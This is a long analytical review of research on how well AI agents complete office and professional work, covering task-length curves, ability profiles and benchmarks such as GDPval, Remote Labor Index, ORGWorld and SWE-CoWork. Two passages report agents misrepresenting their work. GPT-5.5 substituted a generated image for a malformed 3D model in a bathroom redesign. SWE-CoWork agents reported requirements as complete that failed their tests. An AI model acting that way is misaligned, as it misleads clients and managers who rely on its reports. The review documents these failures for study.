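To measure the effect of length, Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and higher values mean a better one. The fitted curve is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes).

For a ten-minute task, log₁₀(minutes) is 1, so the log-odds are 0.75 and the chance of success is

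1 / (1 + e^−0.75) ≈ 68%.

The chance falls to 62% for a 100-minute task and to 55% for one of 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. Making a task a hundred times longer therefore lowers the chance by only 13 percentage points.

Such a small effect is of little use for predicting single failures. Given 100 ten-minute tasks and 100 tasks that take 1,000 minutes, a model would probably do about 68 of the short ones and 55 of the long ones well enough to use. The best guess for any single task of either length is still success, because the predicted success rate doesn't drop below 50% until a task takes about 100 hours. The study's pseudo-R², which measures how much a factor improves predictions of individual ratings (0 means not at all), is 0.005 for length. Adding the model's release date raises it to 0.015, so knowing how new a model is helps more than knowing how long the task is, but neither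 helps much.

Even this small effect comes partly from differences between occupations. Architecture and engineering tasks take 21 hours on average and have a 55% success rate, while healthcare support tasks take 1.3 hours and have a 68% success rate. Engineering may be harder for reasons unrelated to length. Comparing tasks within the same occupation and adjusting for who the raters were reduced the slope from −0.27 to −0.17.

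The slope also varies between fields. It is −0.39 in personal care and service but only −0.14 in office and administrative support, where a tenfold increase in length lowers success by three or four percentage points. In about half of the occupational groups, including legal work, the effect of length is not statistically significant. But legal tasks received only 600 ratings, so their true slope could be as steep as the average.

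Larger models did better than smaller ones on tasks of every length, but their lead shrank from about ten points on ten-minute tasks to six on 1,000-minute tasks. Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount at every length, so Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI progress resembles a rising tide.

### Why task length seems to double every 2.7 months

Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. That sounds like an extraordinary pace, but it largely reflects how flat the curve is. For the best models of each period, they estimated

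log-odds = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(minutes) + 0.411 × (years since January 2023).

A yearly gain of 0.411 would raise a success rate of 60% to about 69%. This is rapid progress, but not a revolution. To express it as task length, one has to ask how much longer a task could get in a year without lowering the success rate. The increase in length has to cancel the gain, so log₁₀(minutes) can rise by

0.411 / 0.308 ≈ 1.33,

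and 10^1.33 is about 22. Tasks could be 22 times as long after a year, which means a doubling every 2.7 months. If the curve were about three and a half times as steep, with a slope of −1.08, the same yearly gain would double the length only every nine or ten months.

Success rates and task lengths give very different impressions of the same models' progress. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70%. By the same formula, the length of task at which models succeed 60% of the time rose from an hour and a half to about 70 hours. An employer who read only the second figure might expect a model to do two weeks of someone's work, even though it had become only moderately better at everything. Yet the length at which models succeed 80% of the time never exceeded about five minutes. Because task lengths can give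 such different impressions, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

### METR's steeper curves for software

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measurements of task length and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Agents then attempt each task six times, and programs check the results. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the success rate to the time people need for a task. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

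Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons from METR's data file. GPT-5.4 had a 50% horizon of 5.7 hours and an 80% horizon of about 54 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 12 hours and 70 minutes, and for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview they were 17.4 and 3.1 hours. Two points are enough to reconstruct a model's curve, so we can compare GPT-5.4's with the one from the MIT study:

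| Task length | Mertens and colleagues, all 41 models | METR, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 93% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 72% |
| 1,000 minutes | 55% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 is newer than all 41 models, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. In METR's tests, models almost always succeed at short tasks and usually fail at long ones.

The newest models have moved well past these figures. METR had warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

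The same update, however, found much weaker results on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An employer therefore can't assume that a model with a one-week horizon can do every kind of week-long task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar trends but different horizons. METR expects horizons for economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

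The horizons are also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

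### Tasks of the same length

Even in software, length predicts difficulty better for some tasks than for others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute task to a 30-minute one therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Many office tasks, such as answering an email or tidying up notes, take between 2 and 30 minutes. If office work resembles software in this respect, the length of these tasks won't help much in predicting which ones a model will fail.

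Tasks of the same length can also have very different outcomes. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours, meaning that it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length or luck therefore decided the outcome for most of these tasks. An office that gives a model the same kind of task every week could learn more from a few trials than from timing a person.

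METR also defines a long task more narrowly than by total hours worked. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or agents could divide them up. By that definition, sorting 200 survey comments isn't a long task even if it takes an afternoon. Debugging a complicated program does count as one, because each fix can reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

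### Why are the curves so different?

Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for why their curve is flatter than METR's. METR's tests include tasks that take only seconds, which models almost never fail. These tasks could make METR's curve steeper, but leaving out the shortest ones changes its slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Combining many models in one curve could also have hidden steeper curves for individual models, but those curves were flat too.

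Errors in the estimated times are harder to dismiss. METR timed people at work, while the MIT study asked workers to estimate how long tasks take, and random errors in those estimates would flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs, which they consider implausible. But their calculation adds errors to the workers' estimates as if the estimates were exact. If the estimates already contain the errors, a rough calculation suggests that a typical error of a factor of about 2.4 would be enough. Even then, errors would have to account for about three quarters of the variation in the estimates, so they probably explain only part of the gap between the two slopes.

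Software tasks may also have more steps that depend on one another. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result. It would have a 90% chance of completing 10 steps, a 37% chance of completing 100 and almost no chance of completing 1,000. In much office writing, the parts depend less on one another. A reply to a client may take longer because there is more to read, but one badly written paragraph doesn't make the next one wrong.

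Mertens and colleagues express this idea as a slope of −γ/σ, where γ measures how quickly the number of dependent steps grows as tasks get longer, and σ measures how much outcomes vary for other reasons. A flat curve could mean that γ is small, as the researchers suspect, or that σ is large. Inconsistent ratings would also flatten the curve in much the same way, so the slope alone can't show that office tasks have few dependent steps.

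Grading is therefore another possible explanation. Automated tests usually detect software that doesn't run, but someone reading a plan may not notice that it wouldn't work. But grading would have to be extremely careless to explain the whole difference. Suppose models really succeeded at 90% of ten-minute tasks and 10% of 1,000-minute tasks. To produce success rates of 68% and 55%, raters would have to accept about 70% of the good answers and 53% of the bad ones, which is not much better than guessing. Experienced workers can probably do better, but we can't be sure, because almost every answer had only one rater and the study therefore can't show how often two would agree. The researchers did use attention checks, and they discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected.

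People can also be stricter graders than programs. Agents performed substantially worse when METR had their work scored as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be too messy for a colleague to use. Scores probably depend on how closely the grader inspects the work, and raters in the MIT study had only a short text to inspect.

The choice of tasks seems the most likely reason for most of the gap. According to the workers' estimates, one task in ten takes 25 hours or more, yet the models' answers had at most 700 words. Writing 700 words doesn't take 25 hours, so most of the time presumably goes on other work, such as gathering information, consulting colleagues and checking records. In the study, the prompt already contained the information, so the model's task was much shorter than the one the worker had in mind. A procurement officer might need a week to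 choose a supplier, but only an hour to write the recommendation once the quotes and references have been gathered.

Mertens and colleagues also think the difference in tasks may matter, though they emphasise that METR's tasks have more definite answers. They argue that the word limit should have hurt performance most on long tasks and so made the curve steeper. This would be true if raters noticed what was missing from the long answers, but omissions are easy to overlook, particularly when the rater has only the answer and a short description of the task.

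### What the 60% covers

The success rates apply only to tasks that passed GPT-4's screening, which removed more than a third of the O*NET tasks. If models could do none of the removed tasks, and the rated tasks were typical of those that passed, a 60% success rate would mean success on about 38% of all O*NET tasks.

Putting everything in one prompt also removed some of the hardest parts of the work, such as opening files, noticing that two documents disagree and asking someone for a missing figure. On Surge AI's tax assignments, which come with many files, the best model passed only 10.8% of the time, even though it was newer than any model in the MIT study. The standards also differed, since Surge used a detailed list of criteria while the MIT raters gave an overall impression. The 60% figure shouldn't be read as the share of an office's real assignments that a model could finish alone.

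Raters also saw no answers written by people, so we don't know how often they would have accepted a competent worker's answers. If they would have rejected one in ten, a model that scored 60% would be 30 points behind a competent worker, though it is 40 points short of a perfect score.

### Projections to 2030

Mertens and colleagues project that, if progress continues at the same rate, the best models will complete most of these tasks without edits 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, depending on the task's length. The range is 85% to 96% for work of average-worker quality and 78% to 91% for work of superior quality. They don't expect near-perfect success at average-worker quality until around 2035. Failures halve only about every two to three years, so each additional percentage point of success takes longer to gain.

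The researchers describe these figures as an upper bound, because computing power may become too expensive to keep increasing, and algorithms and hardware may improve more slowly. METR's November results show no slowdown in software so far. The greater weakness is that the projection takes a trend measured between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025 and extends it to the end of the decade. Small differences in the shape of the curve could matter a lot near 100%, although an alternative shape gave similar results. Raters may also reject a few good answers however much models improve, which would limit the scores.

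The formula can be tested much sooner than 2030. It predicts that a leading model released in December 2026 will succeed on about 81% of 90-minute tasks. A new round of ratings with current models would show whether the trend has held. The formula does not predict how much work employers will automate, which also depends on cost and on how easily a company can give a model the information it needs.

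### Predicting success from what a task demands

Length can't distinguish between an hour spent copying figures into a form and an hour spent working out why they don't add up. Zhou and colleagues try to capture such differences with a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It has four steps:

1. GPT-4o rates each test question on 18 scales, most of which run from 0 to 5 or above. They cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people, several kinds of knowledge, the volume of work, and how unusual the question is. A further rating records how hard it is to guess the right answer.
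2. The model being tested answers all the questions. For each scale, the researchers take the questions on which no other demand is higher, and fit a curve showing how the success rate falls as the demand rises.
3. The level at which the curve crosses 50% becomes the model's ability on that scale.
4. A separate program, called an assessor, learns from the ratings and the model's past results to predict whether it will get a new question right.

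Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences. It answers more than half of the questions correctly at level 4 and fewer than half at level 5. Its average score on the 3,785 questions behind this curve was 62%. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest questions would bring the average below 40%, but the model's ability would still be 4.3 because its accuracy at each level would not change.

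Comparing a task's demands with a model's abilities can suggest why the model will fail at it. Suppose a manager uses a model with an ability of 4 in quantitative reasoning but only 2 in understanding other people. The model could probably work out a fair severance payment, but it would be likely to mishandle the conversation with the employee if that required a 4 in understanding people. Making the payment easier to calculate wouldn't help with the conversation. The manager would have to find a model that understands people better or write that part personally.

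Zhou and colleagues compared the assessor with predictions from embeddings and from language models trained for the purpose. On questions similar to those it had learned from, the assessor was about as good as the best alternatives at separating successes from failures. Its probabilities were considerably more accurate. When it predicted a 70% chance of success, the model being assessed came closer to succeeding 70% of the time. The assessor's advantage was greatest on tasks and whole benchmarks it hadn't seen before. This matters in an office, where assignments change from month to month.

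GPT-4o's ratings seem reasonable, since their rank correlation with levels that five people had agreed on averaged 0.86. The ability scores also show some sensible patterns. Knowledge scores depend mostly on a model's size, while models that reason at length before answering do better at logic, quantities and, perhaps surprisingly, understanding other people.

But the evidence is much weaker for office work than for exam questions. The study used 15 models and questions from 20 existing benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks hardly test the ability to understand other people, and few of the questions demand much skill in expressing ideas. Both abilities are central to writing a delicate email or diplomatic minutes. ADeLe may work just as well for these tasks, but its success with chemistry and maths problems doesn't establish that. The method also depends on someone being able to tell whether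 an answer is right. If two managers would disagree about whether a proposal is good, a rating of the task's demands can't predict both of their judgments.

### Several tasks at once

An office worker seldom gets one task at a time with everything attached. Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent's First Day*, built a simulated workplace, Trainee-Bench, in which an agent plays a new trainee. Each of its 50 scenarios contains between two and six tasks, such as auditing transactions, planning an event or attending a meeting at a set time. Some of the necessary information is missing from the instructions, so the agent has to find it in files or ask simulated colleagues. The table gives the percentage of tasks that five of the models completed:

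| Model | 2 tasks | 3 tasks | 4 tasks | 5 tasks | 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 47 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Grok 4 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 24 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 | 17 | 35 | 20 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20 | 23 | 35 | 23 | 21 |

A heavier workload appears to hurt some models but not others. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 did worse with six tasks than with two. GPT-4o's results fell sharply between two tasks and three and then stayed about the same, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1 did best with four. These differences are uncertain because the samples are small. With about ten scenarios for each workload, the two-task results cover only around 20 tasks per model, so one more success would raise a model's score by about five percentage points.

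Task difficulty made a clearer difference. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1 each completed 37% of the easy tasks but only 8% of the hard ones, and Grok 4 fell from 34% to 7%. Gemini 3 Flash fell less, from 46% to 32%. The hard tasks required more steps and also hid more of the information, so this comparison can't show which of the two caused the drop.

A further experiment suggests that finding the information and deciding how to use it was a large part of the problem. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-4o hints on a set of hard tasks, and its average score, which includes credit for partly finished work, rose from 0.24 to 0.83. The hints simplified the planning as well as supplying missing facts, but the results show that GPT-4o could do most of the work once it knew what to do. Feedback on earlier tasks helped much less. When GPT-4o did similar tasks the day after receiving feedback, its score rose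 by only 0.04 on hard tasks and fell by 0.11 on easy ones. The lessons it drew from its mistakes often didn't apply to the next day's tasks.

GPT-4o is an old model, and the best model in the main test, GLM-5, completed 45% of its tasks. Current models would probably do much better. Telling an agent where the relevant files are and whom to ask is still a sensible precaution, since it takes a few minutes and may help more than giving the agent fewer tasks.

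### Which predictor to use

For a large number of written tasks with all the information supplied, the success rate on similar work is the best starting point for predicting how many will fail. If two thirds of a model's answers to routine enquiries are usable, a manager can expect about 67 usable answers out of 100, and longer enquiries should lower that figure only slightly. Length predicts failure much better in software and other work where an early mistake ruins what follows, at least for tasks that take a person more than half an hour.

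The demands of a particular task are a better guide than its length to whether a model will succeed at it. Full ADeLe predictions require a model's results on thousands of rated questions, which few offices will have. But a manager can ask what the hardest part of a task is, and whether the model has succeeded at something similar before.

An agent's chance of failure may also depend on how much of the necessary information is missing from its instructions. Suppose a manager could delegate either a day's work comparing six complete tenders or a 20-minute reply to a complaint. If only two colleagues know the customer's history and they have never written it down, the agent will probably do better with the tenders.

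## What happens when tasks are joined into a deliverable, a project or a working day?

After comparing six tenders, an employee usually still has to turn the comparison into a report for the board, get a missing figure from the finance team, and deal with whatever else comes in before the deadline. Researchers have tested AI on these larger units of work, from one finished document to a simulated nine-hour day.

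The size of the unit of work seems to matter less than the kind of work, how much information the agent gets, and how strict the scoring is. Results don't get steadily worse as the unit gets larger. In mid-2026, the best agent in a test of freelance projects did acceptable work on about one project in six. In December, the best agent in a test of whole working days completed every duty without breaking a rule on more than two thirds of the days.

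### Single deliverables

The best-known test of finished deliverables is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 mostly digital occupations with large total wages, from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or slide deck that a professional produced in response. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

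The published scores come from 220 of these tasks. A professional in the same occupation reads the request and ranks at least two unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

At the launch in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that matched the professionals would score above 50%. For example, if two equally good accountants competed and graders called 10% of the comparisons a tie, each would win 45% of the time, and so win or tie 55% of the time.

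Opus 4.1 is now an old model, and OpenAI's own models had been improving on the test at a roughly steady rate, so current models presumably score well above 47.6%. According to Epoch AI, the public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a figure for wins plus ties, so a newer score may or may not include ties. Small gaps between models also mean little, since two graders agreed only 71% of the time. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind either, because Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

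The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently failed to deliver promised files. GPT-5 followed instructions better but lost mainly on formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers added a prompt telling it to check its work and look at the finished pages, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of its losses had therefore come from not checking its output. Even with the prompt, 64% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors, down from 86%.

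Artificial Analysis publishes a similarly named ranking, GDPval-AA. Like the votes on LMArena, it compares models only with each other, so a high rank is not evidence that a model performs as well as humans.

GDPval also leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. The request contains all the context, the model cannot ask questions, and the test excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people or on unwritten knowledge. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request gave them less context.

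### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) judges work on 240 projects by whether a client would find the result worth paying for. Most of the projects are past jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers on Upwork. They include architecture, product design, video, audio, games and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and some took over 100.

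The agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the work failed. Evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would still agree about 94% of the time. However, the researchers rechecked every deliverable that had passed, which should have removed most undeserved successes.

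In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two. Manus's six projects were worth less than average, totaling $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate had risen to 15.8% by mid-2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Earlier reports gave Fable 5 a rate of 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

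The increase reflects changes in the setup as well as better models. The newer agents could use more than 30 professional applications and work for up to 24 hours on a project. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. An office that gave Fable 5 one prompt and took the first result shouldn't expect it to do as well. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50, because it costs more for the same amount of text. The researchers chose budgets that would let most projects finish, so the larger budget probably doesn't explain much of Fable 5's lead.

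### Which projects succeed

In the 2025 test, agents did best when they could do most of the work by processing text, writing code, or generating sound or a single image. They separated vocals from the accompaniment in a song, made sound effects for a retro video game, designed logos and advertisements, wrote reports and built interactive charts.

Mazeika and colleagues also sorted the evaluators' reasons for rejecting work. Poor quality affected 45.6% of deliverables, missing or unfinished parts 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files 14.8%. A deliverable could have several faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to the next. Agents often couldn't check their own work, particularly when this meant looking at a building from several angles or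 playing through a game.

Newer agents make fewer crude errors, but their work can still have flaws that show up on close inspection. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were too roughly designed for professional work.

GPT-5.5 caused a more troubling problem in a bathroom redesign for which the client wanted realistic pictures of the new room. The 3D model it built was malformed and had no surface textures, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model. A client who looked only at the picture might approve a room that nobody had designed.

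An LLM judge is likely to miss this kind of substitution, because it would have to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry. The Center for AI Safety tested a judge that it had adjusted to match people's overall verdict on earlier models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer compare two versions, but measuring the share of projects a model can automate requires human evaluators.

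The automation rate is weak evidence of how models perform on ordinary office work. The index leaves out projects that require a team or discussion with the client, and much of what remains is design, 3D modelling or video. An office that mainly produces written reports could well see a rate above 15.8%, and an architecture practice could see a lower one.

The agents' success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional needed for a project went up. Length had even less effect here than in the MIT study's worker ratings. The models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a trained musician, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

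### Specialist work checked by programs

Human evaluation is expensive, so *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses work that a program can check. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, many of which took days or weeks. It has 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, including finance, law, manufacturing and film production. In one task, an agent has to insert a running cheetah from one video into a race in another, matching the colours and movement.

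For many tasks, the grading program gives no credit unless the agent meets a basic condition. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would hit something it shouldn't, even if the rest of the part would have been accurate. When a program can't judge the output, as with a video clip, an LLM judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions about it.

The main results cover 152 public tasks. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, did best, with full marks on 24.0% of them, followed by Fable 5 in Claude Code with 22.0%. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) gives Codex 26.2% overall and 8.6% on the hardest tasks, but the paper's table shows zero on the hardest tasks. The two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the paper.

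Codex often did much of a task without finishing it. On the easiest group of tasks, it got full marks 38.1% of the time, but its average score with partial credit was 64.7%. No agent completed more than one of the hardest 38 tasks, but a low pass rate is partly built into that group, which Sun and colleagues describe as the tasks on which most agents score zero. The middle group is more informative about the range of work because it has at least one task from every field. The best agent completed 23.6% of it.

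In about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code, it had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, which the researchers attributed mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge. When agents don't know how a professional would do something, they tend to write a quick script. About a third of the public tasks call mainly for software with a graphical interface, but agents seldom used one. A script can work if it produces the same result, but it may miss problems that the professional's software would have shown, such as a part that doesn't fit.

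GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 averaged about 50% to 55% on business and legal tasks, which were in the middle of the range. Education tasks averaged below 25%.

### A simulated working day

In a project, an agent can usually work on one thing until it's finished. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on a simulated working day, when they have to switch between tasks. Each of its 56 simulated companies has nine business systems, 15 simulated colleagues and a handbook of 29 documents (EconoTimes, *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*, 2026). Over a nine-hour day, the agent handles routine requests while moving a larger project forward, and new requests and events arrive as it works. Only colleagues in other departments can do some parts of the project, so the agent has to ask for those parts in time.

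A program checks the results, the deadlines and whether the agent did anything prohibited. A day counts as solved only if the agent completes every required duty and takes no prohibited action, so an agent that missed one required approval would fail the day.

Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%), and 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. With only 56 days, chance could account for some of the eight-day gap between the top two, but not for their lead over most of the other models.

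A success rate of 69.6% is impressive under such a strict rule, and an employee would presumably fail some of these days too. But it still means about one and a half failed days in a five-day week. If one day's result doesn't affect the next, the chance of a full week without a failed day is

0.696^5 ≈ 0.16,

or 16%. How much this matters depends on the failures. The score treats a late reply to a colleague and a forbidden payment alike.

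The test is also easier than a real office in some respects. The rules are in a handbook, and reviewers checked that each day could be completed. A program checks mainly outcomes, so a tactless email might pass if it got the colleague to do what was needed.

### Losing track of the work

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests similar work but tracks individual requirements, which gives a more detailed picture of where an agent went wrong than the share of days solved. Its 101 assignments are in software development, and the agent works with 26 simulated colleagues. The agent starts with a short handover note and has to find the remaining requirements by asking people and reading records, some of which conflict.

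Agents were good at working out whom to ask. When Claude Opus 5.5 had a question, it asked the right person first 93% of the time, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents did not follow up when someone put off answering. They also left work unfinished after learning what was needed, and 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests.

These are ordinary office mistakes. An assistant might ask the finance team for a budget figure, hear that it will come after lunch, never ask again, and report that the budget is done. A manager reading the report would have no reason to ask about the figure. Agents in ORGWorld also depended on colleagues to finish parts of the project, so some of the failed days there probably involved the same mistakes.

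Agents have more trouble keeping track of their work when they handle more tasks at once. In Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work*, the completion rate of three agent systems fell from 16.7% to 8.7% as the number of tasks under way rose from 12 to 46. The number of finished tasks still rose, from about two to about four. A manager might accept that if the goal is to get as much done as possible, but if every task has to be done, there would be many more unfinished tasks to sort out.

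### Why the results differ so much

The four main tests measure different things, and their best results come from models released at different times.

| Test | Who judges | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals in the same occupation | At least as good as a professional's deliverable | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Trained human evaluators | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, 2026) |
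| Agents' Last Exam | Mostly programs | Full marks | 24.0% (GPT-5.5 in Codex, 2026) |
| ORGWorld | Programs | Every duty done and nothing forbidden | 69.6% (Claude Fable 5.2, 2026) |

Fable 5.2's high score in ORGWorld may partly reflect that it is a newer model. But improvement over time can't explain why the best agents in the same autumn scored 47.6% on GDPval and only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compared the AI's work with a professional's and counted ties as successes.

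File type is probably a large part of the explanation. GDPval has some video, audio and design files, but the occupations it covers mostly produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Many freelance projects end in a 3D model, an animation or a video, where the agent has to see whether the result looks right. Language models can check their own text much more easily than they can spot a visual error, such as a staircase in a floor plan that leads into a wall. This would also help explain ORGWorld's results, because its long working day consists largely of messages, records and rules, which models handle best.

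The tests also differ in how much the agent has to find out. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply everything in a brief and a set of input files, while an employee usually has a shared drive full of old drafts and unrelated messages. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tested the effect of this extra material by building the company before the task. Agents met 76.7% of the criteria when experts had chosen the materials for each task, and 68.0% when the agents had everything the employee could see. Too much information can therefore cause failures as well as too little, and a manager who picks out the relevant files is doing part of the work.

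AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, is a more extreme case, with projects meant to last several weeks. The agent has to work from thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Fable 5 came first but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Strict scoring only partly explains this result, since no model reached 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks.

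Instructions can also change partway through a task. The brief stays the same in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but in ORGWorld, new events during the day can change which job is most urgent, and the agent also has to continue its earlier work. Fable 5.2's score shows that a current agent can often do this when the company's rules are written down. Most other models' low scores are harder to interpret, because the same days also tested whether agents could coordinate, meet deadlines and use the handbook.

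### When everything has to be right

All-or-nothing scoring has a large effect on its own. Suppose a board report has 20 requirements and an agent meets each of them 97% of the time. If the failures are independent, so that missing one requirement doesn't make missing another any more or less likely, the chance of meeting all 20 is

0.97^20 ≈ 0.54,

or 54%. A rubric that gives partial credit would score the same agent at 97%.

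Small improvements on each requirement therefore make a large difference to the share of reports completed. An agent that meets each requirement 99% of the time would complete 82% of such reports, and one that manages 92% would complete 19%. This may help explain the wide spread of scores in ORGWorld. If each day had 20 independent requirements, Fable 5.2's result would mean it met about 98% of them. A model that solved just under 20% of the days would be meeting about 92%, so it would look almost as good as Fable 5.2 on most individual duties.

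Independence is a simplification, however, because failures on the same piece of work often have a common cause. Suppose the agent misreads the brief for 3% of the reports, gets everything in those reports wrong, and produces the rest perfectly. It still meets 97% of the requirements on average, but now 97% of the reports are complete. Or suppose the agent always meets 19 of the requirements and meets the last one, a difficult cash-flow forecast, only 40% of the time. The average is again 97%, since

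(19 × 100% + 40%) / 20 = 97%,

but only 40% of the reports are complete. With an average of 97%, these are the two extremes, and the independent case lies between them.

The results of SWE-CoWork look more like the case with a few difficult requirements. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests of their software but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments. If every test were equally hard and the failures were independent, a rise from 63% to 79% would have raised the completion rate from just under 8% to about a quarter. Missing information evidently caused some of the test failures, but most assignments still failed for other reasons.

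An employer can tell which pattern applies by comparing a few failed outputs. If the cash-flow forecast is wrong every time, a person can take over the forecast and leave the rest of the report to the agent. If a different requirement fails each time, someone has to check all 20 requirements.

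## How much correcting does the output need, and does it still save time?

A model that drafts an hour's work in two minutes saves little time if someone then spends 50 minutes checking and correcting the draft. Most workers say they change the output only slightly, and many say AI saves them time. Both answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because people can overlook errors and misjudge how long the work would have taken without AI.

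### What workers report

The most direct evidence on editing comes from Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults. The polling company Ipsos (2026) ran the survey using a panel designed to represent the whole population, and reports a margin of error of three percentage points for the full sample. The survey asked about ten work tasks based on O*NET, including analysing data, reading work documents, maintaining records and designing software. For each, workers said whether they used AI, how much of the task it did, how much they edited the output and whether the task now took less time.

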